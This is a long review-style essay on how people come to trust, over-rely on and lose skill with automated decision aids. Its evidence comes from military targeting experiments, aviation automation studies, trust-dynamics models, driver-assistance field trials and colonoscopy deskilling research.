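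The study is important because much of the legal and ethical writing on AI targeting assumes that officers will come to approve the system's recommendations without scrutiny. Shereshevsky points out that scholars have often repeated this assumption without testing it. The study is also far larger than any other military experiment on the subject.

This does not show that participants relied on the aid too little, because the study reports their willingness to approve a strike, not whether their decisions were right. Greater caution was appropriate if the AI's intelligence was less dependable than the human officers', or if participants had good reason to think so. Approval also evidently reflects much more than opinions of the software. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security that cites the paper's tables, it was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt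 vengeful towards the enemy.

A preference for human sources also does not rule out overreliance on AI. If participants approved 80 per cent of strikes when the intelligence came from an officer and 70 per cent when it came from the AI, but only half of the strikes in each group were justified, they would be favouring the officer while still approving far too many of the AI's recommendations. To detect this, an experimenter would have to include recommendations known to be wrong and measure how often participants approve them.

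The effect of extra detail also has two possible interpretations. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which give the reasons or data behind a recommendation, led to more thoughtful evaluation. That would be a benefit if participants used the detail to separate good recommendations from bad ones. But detail can also make any recommendation more persuasive, and a rise in approvals would not show which had happened. The earlier experiments give some reason for caution, since attempts to improve how people relied on AI advice had mixed results.

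The source of the advice mattered to the Israeli participants but hardly at all to the West Point cadets, and the stakes are one plausible reason. Horowitz and Kahn note that research on algorithm aversion finds people become more cautious about algorithms as decisions become more serious, and the Israeli result was strongest where the strike would do the most harm. The tasks also differed, since cadets reconsidered an answer of their own while the Israeli participants judged a case that someone or something else had put together. The two groups also came from different armed forces, so these studies alone can't show which difference was responsible.

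The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes a project in which researchers put participants through realistic simulations involving lethal force and recorded what they did. They concluded that people do not necessarily give any weight to data from an AI tool, although most researchers assume that they will. An operator who ignores the aid avoids its errors but gets none of its benefits, and researchers could easily mistake this behaviour for excellent judgement in an experiment.

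Shereshevsky thinks the greater danger of targeting aids is the number of targets they produce, and compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI that finds 50 a day. This argument is theoretical, and the experiments did not test it. An officer who hesitates over a single AI-generated strike in a survey might be less careful with the fortieth of the day.

### What aviators say and what they do

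Some studies of military attitudes to AI measure only self-reported trust. For example, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an October 2023 survey experiment at two US war colleges. Respondents considered a hypothetical war and rated their trust in a new AI technology from 1 to 5. The experiment varied how US forces used the technology, for what purpose and with what oversight. Such surveys can show which features officers find reassuring, but they help predict behaviour only if people who report more trust also rely on the system more.

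The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory checked this with 17 active-duty aviators. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), each aviator completed four trials of a computer-based flying task similar to the one in the classic complacency experiment. They had to manage several subtasks at once and could hand four of them to automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The researchers asked how much the aviators tended to trust technology in general and how much they trusted this automation. They also logged how long each aviator left the automation on and whether the aviator had switched it on unprompted or after a prompt.

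Aviators who were more trusting of technology in general also reported more trust in the automation, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. The situation mattered more. They were more likely to turn on the automation unprompted for subtasks that changed constantly, such as tracking and resource management, and more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Automation they switched on themselves also tended to account for more of the total time in use.

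Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect. In a group that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But in the West Point regression, which had a larger sample, attitudes to AI also did not predict who would follow its wrong advice. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on the overall trust index but made fewer errors of this kind. A commander whose staff express healthy scepticism in a survey therefore can't assume that they are checking recommendations.

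A busy aviator who accepts a prompt may be making a good decision, since more use of automation went with better task scores in this study, although it did not make the aviators feel less busy. But a heavy workload also leaves less time to notice when the automation is wrong. Ranes and colleagues recommend prompts that respond to workload, along with designs that leave the operator in control. Before adopting this approach for targeting software, a military would want to know whether people accept prompts just as readily from the less reliable automation.

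### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

The most realistic of these experiments took place in an F-16 simulator. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 28 people fly missions against enemy air defences with the help of four uncrewed combat aircraft, which they directed from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were pilots with military backgrounds and an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes.

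Every mission contained five radar contacts, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet combined data from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score for each contact, and under the rules of engagement a score above 80 per cent was a recommendation to attack. If the tablet gave a decoy a score of 90 per cent, for example, the pilot could attack it, dismiss it, or open the readings from the individual aircraft to check whether they supported the score. The researchers could therefore see whether the pilot followed, checked or rejected the recommendation.

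Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, and the scale on the tablet blinked if 45 seconds passed without a rating. Scielzo and Lin report that these ratings were diagnostic of trust-related behaviour. The Army aviators' questionnaires were not, possibly because the aviators filled them in after a trial. A rating given during a mission reflects what has just happened, and may even follow from the participant's behaviour, as when a pilot rejects a recommendation and then gives a low score to match. Asking so often could also make people think more about the system's reliability.

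The order of events within each mission lets researchers watch trust change. In one mission the tablet was wrong about the first three contacts and right about the last two. In another it was right about the first two and then wrong about three. After each attack or classification, participants received a report on whether they had been correct, so they could learn quickly from a mistake. Combat pilots cannot count on such feedback. If they destroy a decoy and nobody inspects the site, they may go on believing the system was right.

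The design has some problems. Scielzo and Lin also wanted to study workload, so in two of the four missions some fishing boats turned hostile and the pilot had to steer around them. The tablet was right about seven of the ten contacts in those missions but only two of the ten in the quieter ones, so a simple comparison of busy and quiet missions would mix up the effects of workload and accuracy. Overall, the tablet was wrong about 11 of the 20 contacts. This is a good way to study distrust, but pilots would not become complacent about a system that fails more often than not. The simulator's metal shell also interfered with the wrist sensors and ruined much of the physiological data, which could happen in other studies that try to measure trust without asking about it.

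### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which serving battle managers worked through simulated battle problems with and without AI tools that suggest courses of action. The Air Force reported the results of its own trials. They cover how quickly people and tools came up with options, how many they produced and whether the options would have worked.

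These are sensible measures for deciding whether a tool is worth having, but they do not show how the battle managers treated its suggestions. If nine plans in ten are workable, the tool will score well, but the staff may still approve the unworkable one. The organisers could test for this with little extra effort by inserting some plans they knew to be bad and recording who noticed.

### What one session can show

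A single session is a good way to test whether changing one thing affects people's decisions. The cadets responded to a sentence about testing, and the Israeli personnel responded to the source of the intelligence and the likely collateral damage. An armed force could use similar sessions to compare two displays before buying either.

The error rates are much less likely to carry over to daily use, partly because they depend on how often the aid fails. The West Point AI was wrong half the time, the F-16 tablet a little more than half the time, and the Army's automation 10 to 30 per cent of the time. None of the participants received a long run of correct advice. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which Maven's users do not do, so 8.3 per cent could be an underestimate even for equally capable people.

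A single session also tests only a person's first impression of a system. The Israeli participants' caution could fade as they got used to the aid, or a bad strike could strengthen it. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces, which would show how widely the result applies. Testing the same cadets again after a year or two in their units would be at least as useful.

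## Studies that followed the same users over time

If the West Point cadets used a targeting aid for a year, they might learn where it goes wrong, or they might stop checking for errors. Few researchers have followed military users long enough to find out. The closest examples are studies of fighter pilots whose aircraft can automatically avoid a crash, and of a small crew testing a self-flying aeroplane. The most detailed records of how behaviour changes as people get used to automation come from car drivers.

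### How trust should change with experience

Most research on trust takes what Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call a "snapshot", usually a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. They built a model that estimates a person's trust after every task instead. It expresses trust as a number between 0 and 1 and calculates it from two running totals:

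trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each time the machine succeeds, *a* grows by a fixed success weight. Each time it fails, *b* grows by a fixed failure weight. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before they have any experience of the machine, and both weights differ from person to person. (Formally, *a* and *b* are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its mean.)

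A hypothetical analyst starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2. A correct recommendation adds 1 to *a*, and an error adds 3 to *b*. Trust starts at 4/6, or 0.67, and after 20 correct recommendations it reaches 24/26, or 0.92. One error then lowers it to 24/29, or 0.83. If the error comes after 200 correct recommendations instead, trust falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

| Correct recommendations before the first error | Trust before the error | Trust after the error | Further correct recommendations needed to regain the earlier level |
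|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 36 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 306 |

An early error lowers trust much more than a late one, although trust takes longer to recover fully from a late error. At one recommendation an hour, the 306 correct recommendations needed for that recovery would take about 38 eight-hour shifts. But trust would stay within about 0.01 of its earlier level throughout, so a single failure would hardly affect the trust of an analyst with a long run of good experience. That is reasonable if the aid is as reliable as before. If a software update has made it worse, the analyst will be slow to notice, because old successes never stop counting in this model.

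Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on what it was a moment ago, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it settles down with repeated use. If the aid's reliability *r* stays constant, trust settles at

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

where *s* is the success weight and *f* is the failure weight. For the invented analyst and an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.75. Someone who gives failures extra weight would therefore go on underrating the aid indefinitely, much as Skitka's students underestimated how many events theirs announced.

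The model assumes that the person learns straight away whether the machine was right, which may be why its result seems to conflict with the worry that long use leads to overreliance. An analyst who accepts a false detection may never find out, and would then count it as a success. If the invented analyst notices only half of the errors, trust settles at 0.86 instead of 0.75, and if they notice none, it climbs towards 1. Checking less would therefore raise the analyst's trust in the aid, just as an improvement in the aid would.

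Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones for about an hour. They steered the drones, looked for threats in the drones' images with help from a detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. Two older models, which Guo and Yang adapted to use the same information, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139.

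The model received each person's first ten ratings and then every tenth one. When it received only every twenty-fifth rating, its error rose to 0.085. A headquarters tracking trust this way would therefore have to keep asking its staff for ratings. Researchers call such frequent measurements intensive longitudinal data, and some have begun to collect them from people paired with autonomous agents in virtual testbeds.

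Not everyone followed the expected curve. Guo and Yang found "oscillators", whose trust swung widely throughout, and "disbelievers", whose trust was always low. Four of the 39 reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did. A group average would hide these people, and a commander would probably want to know who they were. Guo and Yang also caution that they assumed the machine's ability was constant and tested the model over a short period. The assumption of constant ability would not have held for Maven, which had 90-day development cycles.

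### Five sessions of searching for soldiers

In a one-hour study, participants can't go home, think about the aid and come back to it, so Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, spread their experiment over five sessions with two days between them. The duration given in their abstract is several weeks, but at that pace each participant could finish in about two weeks.

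The 53 volunteers viewed 30 images per session and had to decide whether each one showed soldiers. They had 30 seconds to make a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation for five seconds and then had ten seconds to give a final answer. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 before the first image and again after every ten, which gave 20 ratings per person.

Participants received feedback the next day. All three groups saw a ranking of the participants. One group also received scores for their own decisions, the AI's decisions and their final answers. A second group also reviewed six of the images with the correct answers and the AI's explanations. The third group received only the ranking. Fer and colleagues chose this delay because military operators rarely know the truth when they make a decision but are debriefed after each mission. They also point out that an overall score can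 mislead, because an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time may still get one class of cases wrong every time.

They then trained several statistical models to predict the trust ratings. The best one explained about 70 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of 0.65 points. A person's first rating was by far the most useful predictor. The model explained only 52 per cent of the variation without it, and 61 per cent without the person's identity. Leaving out when the rating took place changed the figure by less than one percentage point.

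Fer and colleagues left the first session out of the analysis because trust varied so much in it. If people did most of their learning about the AI in that session, the model covers only the more stable period afterwards, and its results are weak evidence that first impressions last and experience matters little. The model also used information about which ratings came from the same person, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would predict a new operator's trust.

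Fer and colleagues recorded whether each final answer matched the AI's, but used those counts only to help predict trust. They do not report whether reliance or accuracy changed over time. The most useful result on overreliance would have been a comparison of how often people followed wrong recommendations in the first and fifth sessions.

They also do not report how many people dropped out. The analysis contains 848 ratings, 16 for each of the 53 volunteers, so these people evidently completed the later sessions. If others quit because they disliked the AI, the remaining group would look more trusting and more stable than the group that started.

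### A test crew and its self-flying aircraft

Trust can also rise and fall several times in a single flight. The Canadian company Ribbit equipped a two-seat light aeroplane to taxi, take off, fly a route and land by itself, with a safety pilot on board or a pilot supervising from the ground. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. They asked three engineers and two pilots who had taken part to go through the cockpit videos, flight displays and data and estimate how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment.

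The crew members also estimated how much trust the situation required, and they intervened when this threshold rose above their trust. During take-off, the threshold rose with the aircraft's speed, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from an engine failure. In cruise, the software held its course more precisely than the pilots could, and trust slowly increased. The threshold was highest during landing.

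Pilots sometimes took over for reasons other than distrust in the software's safety. On the taxiway, where they saw little risk, some interventions happened because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste. The engineers watching thought the software was working as designed. In tests where the crew deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its response, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control.

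In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) similarly distinguish the trust people have from the trust a task requires. They argue that much research concentrates on sudden events, such as a robot's mistake and the attempt to repair the damage, while trust and the need for it also shift gradually as a mission develops. They suggest that a team can respond by reducing the trust the task requires, for example by giving a person more control for a while.

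An officer may trust a targeting aid's detection enough to send a drone for a closer look but not enough to approve a strike. If overrides double during a battle, officers may trust the aid less, or they may be facing more decisions with serious consequences. A military that monitors how often officers override the aid would need to tell these two explanations apart.

The 200 hours of flight tests are weaker evidence of change over time than their length suggests. Nobody recorded trust during the flights, so five people estimated it later from footage, knowing how each flight had ended. They inferred trust partly from when the pilot had disengaged the autopilot, so explaining the disengagements by a lack of trust is somewhat circular. Most of the authors work for the company that built the system. The published curves cover sample stretches of taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing, and do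 not show whether the crew trusted the aircraft more in 2023 than in 2021.

### F-16 pilots and a system that takes the controls

The US Air Force came closer to a proper long-term study of military users when it introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in September 2014. The system takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn, and returns control once the danger has passed. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a plan to study operational pilots for four years. Researchers had already sent out a large survey and planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

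Pilots had reason to be wary of software that could take control of the aircraft, so its designers made it act as late as possible. Koltai, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the system rolls the wings level and pulls up sharply when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Test pilots had helped to set that limit by flying towards terrain and rating their anxiety. Pilots told the researchers that the system did not intervene any sooner than they would have pulled up themselves.

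Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots, who had a median of two and a half years' experience with Auto-GCAS. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), a further analysis of the same project, found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it didn't give false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work in tests and because it flew the same escape manoeuvre that pilots learn in training. Pilots who respected the engineers had some trust in the system before they had any experience with it, because they expected the engineers to have built something good.

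These interviews asked people to recall how their opinions had formed, and test pilots who help develop a system are not typical users. The later field study looked at ordinary F-16 pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report its first-year results in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, drawing on semi-structured interviews about how pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system and whether it had changed their behaviour. They conclude that pilots generally welcomed Auto-GCAS and trusted it appropriately. Trust grew as the system built up a record of saving lives, but pilots kept a healthy scepticism about it.

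Pilots also tended to blame the system's faults on hardware. In Guo and Yang's model, a failure blamed on a broken part might add little or nothing to *b*, so trust in the software would survive. This is sensible if a part really was broken, but if the software was at fault, pilots would keep trusting it more than they should. Intelligence staff could easily reason the same way about a targeting aid, blaming each bad detection on a poor image.

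Two findings surprised the researchers. First, pilots did not think that an activation harmed their reputation, although Koltai and colleagues had encountered the attitude in parts of the Air Force that good pilots do not crash and would not need such help. Second, Ho and colleagues found that a pair of arrows on the pilot's display, which move together as the system gets ready to act, could change how pilots fly on operations. Lyons and colleagues had already suggested that pilots might use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they could go, which would use up some of the safety margin the system was supposed to add.

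That kind of adaptation may take years to develop, and a pilot might not notice it or mention it in an interview. Flight recordings could show whether pilots flew lower after the system arrived, and maintenance or mission data might show how often they switched it off. The first-year findings instead come from interviews about pilots' trust and behaviour, which leave out any pilot the system failed to save. The interviews can show that pilots had sensible reasons for their opinions, but one year of interviews cannot establish a trend from year to year.

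### Why a rare rescue differs from hourly advice

Auto-GCAS rarely activates. The US Air Force's Air University quotes Lyons, one of the researchers, as saying that it had saved four pilots since 2014. Most F-16 pilots can therefore fly for years without seeing it rescue anyone. By contrast, an analyst who consults an aid once an hour sees 200 recommendations in 25 eight-hour shifts.

In the model, only successes and failures change trust, so a pilot who starts at 0.67 and never experiences an activation would still be at 0.67 after a thousand flights. In practice, pilots learn something from uneventful flights, because each one is evidence that the system does not interfere when it shouldn't. But they have to rely on training, test results and other pilots' stories to judge whether it would save them.

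Guo and Yang's original model leaves out this second-hand knowledge because it covers only one person's own experience. *TIP* (2023) extends this type of model to teams of several people and robots. It draws on online marketplaces, where buyers can judge a seller they have never dealt with by the seller's reputation. For a system like Auto-GCAS, reputation may provide most of the evidence a pilot ever gets, and one widely discussed accident could change a whole squadron's opinion.

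Reliance also means something different in the two cases. A pilot relies on Auto-GCAS by leaving it switched on. It gives no recommendations, so the pilot has no habit of checking them to lose. The pilot also still does the whole job of flying on every sortie, whereas an analyst who works from yellow boxes gets less practice at searching an image, which may lead to skill decay. Overreliance on Auto-GCAS would mean flying more boldly, while overreliance on a targeting aid would mean accepting its recommendations too readily or no longer looking for what it had missed.

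Errors are also easier to notice in the cockpit. A pilot whose aircraft pulls up for no reason knows immediately, unlike a staff officer who approves a false detection. The F-16 studies suggest that military users can form a balanced view of automation they know well, but are a poor guide to how carefully people will check advice that is almost always right.

### Drivers in their first month

Driver assistance is a better comparison in this respect because it runs for long stretches and the driver is supposed to supervise it throughout. Volvo's Pilot Assist controls a car's speed, its distance from the car in front and its position in the lane. The driver must still watch the road, keep at least one hand on the wheel and take over when the system cannot handle a situation.

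The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars with such features to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. The first trial had 20 volunteers, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip* (2020). Ten of them provided the evidence on Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using Pilot Assist became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over the month. By the end, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

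In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) examined whether this would hold for more people. They studied 29 drivers in three groups, who used the cars in place of their own between 2016 and 2019. Analysts noted from motorway footage when drivers were handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar. The researchers then compared the first two weeks with the last two.

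| | Time distracted when driving manually | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| Group A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Group B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| Group B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Group C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| Group C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

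Groups A and B appeared to grow complacent. At first, they were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were monitoring the new system. By the second half of the month, the share of time they spent distracted with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start and showed no similar increase.

These results support the pattern less strongly than the number of groups suggests. Group A consists of the drivers from the original trial, whose footage the researchers analysed again with a slightly different method. Groups B and C are new, but only group B repeated the pattern. The most striking figures also come from very little footage. Group B's 24.7 per cent is based on 0.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, so the group was distracted for about nine minutes in total, and one or two drivers could account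 for much of that. The increase in the odds of distraction was statistically significant for group B, but not for group A.

The finding about hands on the wheel is even less certain. In the new analysis of group A, the odds of driving with both hands off in the last two weeks were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was 3 to 88. Group B almost never took both hands off. Group C did so more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but only about 2 per cent of the time.

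Reagan and colleagues could not determine why group C was different. Its drivers travelled more on motorways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the system, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Volvo dealers had also installed two software updates that the researchers had not asked for. One kept the automatic steering engaged in more places, and the other made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent.

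Another possibility is that people relax after a certain amount of use rather than a certain number of days. Group C drove with Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks of the analysed footage. At that rate, its members would have passed the other groups' total for the month within about three days. They may have gone through the same cautious stage too quickly for a comparison of two-week periods to show it. The data are not enough to confirm this, but anyone who studies a targeting aid should count the recommendations each operator has seen as well as the weeks they have spent in the post.

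Some of the change may also have come from people who stopped using the system, since participants used the automation less in the second half of the month. Suppose five careful drivers are distracted 5 per cent of the time and five careless ones 25 per cent, and all of them use Pilot Assist equally at first. The group average is 15 per cent. If the careful drivers then stop using the system, the average for driving with Pilot Assist rises to 25 per cent, although nobody has become more careless. Reagan and colleagues recognise that drivers who were cautious at first and later gave up on the automation probably made the results of the first trial more pronounced.

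This kind of dropout is easy to overlook because the people stay in the study and disappear from only part of the data. The researchers report excluding only one driver, who had made no motorway trips in the second half. Logs from a targeting system could mislead in the same way if sceptical analysts went back to searching raw images and only colleagues who liked the software kept using it.

The trial measured behaviour directly, a major advantage over interviews and trust ratings, but distraction is not quite the same as overreliance. A driver who eats while the car steers may be taking no more risk than one who eats while steering with one hand. Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, doing something else while driving should be safer with assistance than without it, but say nobody has yet demonstrated this. The trial did not test whether distracted drivers would have noticed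 a failure in time.

### Six to eight weeks on the same commute

AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* reports a somewhat longer project, which followed people who drove partially automated cars on their daily commute for six to eight weeks. The researchers surveyed the drivers' trust at intervals and ran the same experimental session before and after this period. They also asked the drivers to leave the automation off one day a week, so they could compare automated with manual driving throughout the study without assuming that traffic and weather had stayed the same since the first week.

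The results resemble those of groups A and B. According to WKGC's *AAA Research Examines ADAS Use Over Time*, drivers paid more attention with the assistance than without it at first, but after a few weeks they began to relax and do other things. The cars issued more warnings to pay attention as time went on. (The number of warnings is not a perfect measure, since a driver who uses the system more also gives it more opportunities to warn.)

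Tests of mental workload gave mixed results. In the AAA Foundation's experimental sessions, drivers had a higher workload with the automation on than with it off, which may mean they were paying more attention to the road. Reagan and colleagues cite another study that tested the same drivers before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. Driving with the automation became less demanding over that time, but only on the simpler of two motorways.

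Drivers in the AAA project also became more selective about when they used the assistance, preferring light traffic and good weather to demanding conditions. So people can get better at deciding when to use a system while getting worse at watching it. Over a few months, a targeting staff could similarly learn to switch an algorithm off in snow but stop checking what it finds on clear days.

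## Evidence on skill loss after working with automation and AI

A staff that switches off its algorithm in snow needs people who can still search the images themselves. Testing whether they can means taking the software away, which a busy unit has little reason to do while the software is working. The closest evidence comes from tests of airline pilots, doctors, programmers and students.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, distinguish three effects that people often confuse. An analyst who has read raw imagery for years may get worse at it once software does the searching, which is skill decay. A recruit who has always had the software may never learn to search properly. Both may fail to notice, because their results with the software stay good.

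Suppose the experienced analyst finds 85 of 100 hidden launchers alone and 95 with the software. After a year, the analyst finds only 70 alone but still finds 95 with the software, so the unit's records show no change. A recruit who could never find more than 70 alone would produce the same records, but would need initial training rather than the refresher the analyst needs.

### Thinking skills and manual skills

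Skills fade without practice, and Macnamara and colleagues, citing work by Arthur and colleagues, report that the loss is greater in tasks that demand a lot of thought and little physical effort. Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis is a standard source on the subject. Planning or diagnosing a fault takes attention and working memory however often a person has done it, whereas a physical routine becomes almost automatic with enough practice.

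Research on skill decay usually tests people after a period without practice. Analysts with a decision aid still look at images every day and have handed over only part of the work, so their skills may not decay in the same way. The best evidence that they do comes from a study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, which Macnamara and colleagues describe. The pilots had learned to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers with automation handling much of the take-off, cruise and landing.

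When the pilots had to fly without automation, their manual control and instrument scanning were rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. Some lost track of where the aircraft was or what they had to do next. They also failed to make planned changes along the route and had trouble recognising and handling instrument failures.

If targeting skills follow the same pattern, an officer whose software has been down for an hour might still operate the radio and the map easily but lose track of which targets the staff have already checked. The study tested pilots who were already used to automation and did not compare them with their own earlier performance. Some of them may never have been good at navigating without a computer.

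Macnamara and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI would cause faster skill loss than an autopilot does, because it takes over more of the thinking, but they knew of no research that had tested this. AI could conceivably cause slower loss instead, because an aid that points out something suspicious could teach the user what to look for, whereas an autopilot leaves the pilot with little to do for hours.

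### Two studies of colonoscopy

The first real tests have since come from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the lining of the bowel for early signs of cancer while withdrawing a camera. The AI analyzes the same video and marks suspicious spots on the screen, much as Maven draws yellow boxes. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

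In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined the records of four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI in the three months after.

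*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The six most experienced doctors are the fairest comparison with the Polish group.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
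|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 6, each with more than 1,000 colonoscopies |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by eye |
| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 procedures | 28.3% of 1,075 procedures |
| With AI on | 25.3% of 734 | 26.7% of 1,088 |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
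| Timing of the last measurement | On days without AI, while other days still had it | After the AI had gone for good |
| Odds ratio, unaided after against unaided before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the doctors became less likely to find something. The Polish fall was statistically significant and the Norwegian one was not, which makes the studies look contradictory. But the right test is whether the two results differ from each other. The Polish odds ratio is 0.74 times the Norwegian one, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure at 0.54 to 1.03. The gap between the countries could therefore still be chance, though only just. (The Norwegian odds ratio takes no account of differences between patients, but the Polish one is almost the same without that adjustment,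 at 0.70.)

The Norwegian data are consistent with the rate having fallen to as low as about 23 per cent or risen to as high as about 31 per cent. A loss as large as the Polish estimate would have lowered the rate to about 21 per cent, below that range. The Norwegian study is therefore good evidence against a large lasting loss among these six doctors, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

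The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 procedures. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly small growths, and the Norwegian measure excludes growths under 5 mm. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the Polish data would also fit a rise or fall of about half, so this is only a possible explanation.

Pedersen and colleagues favour a different explanation: timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely, and their last phase came on average about four months after the phase with AI. If the loss wears off after a few weeks of unaided work, most of the Norwegian measurements came too late to detect it.

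A Japanese study partly tests this idea, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Fifty-three doctors took part, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a high detection rate kept improving, and those who started with a low rate stayed about the same. If alternating were enough to cause the Polish fall, a similar fall should have appeared here. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and that improvement could hide a modest loss.

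The experienced Norwegians may also have been at little risk of losing skill. They found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and not used it effectively. A doctor who ignores the AI's boxes gets as much practice at searching for polyps as before.

### Did AI cause the fall in Poland?

Procedures at the Polish clinics rose from 795 in the period before AI to 1,382 in the period after. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload, rather than AI, might explain the result. A hurried doctor withdraws the camera faster and sees less. One of the main criticisms in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou,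 2025), a gastroenterologist's commentary on the study, is that the study did not report withdrawal times.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI switched on (25.3 per cent of procedures) than before it was introduced (28.4 per cent). Their own detection may have declined, with the AI making up part of the loss. Alternatively, busier clinics or different patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The researchers could have settled this by following clinics that never introduced AI over the same months, but the study had no such comparison group.

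The fall was also very uneven. Among the five women, the detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, as often happens after an unusually good period. But only four of the 19 doctors improved, and rates fell at all four clinics, so the result does not come from a single bad clinic.

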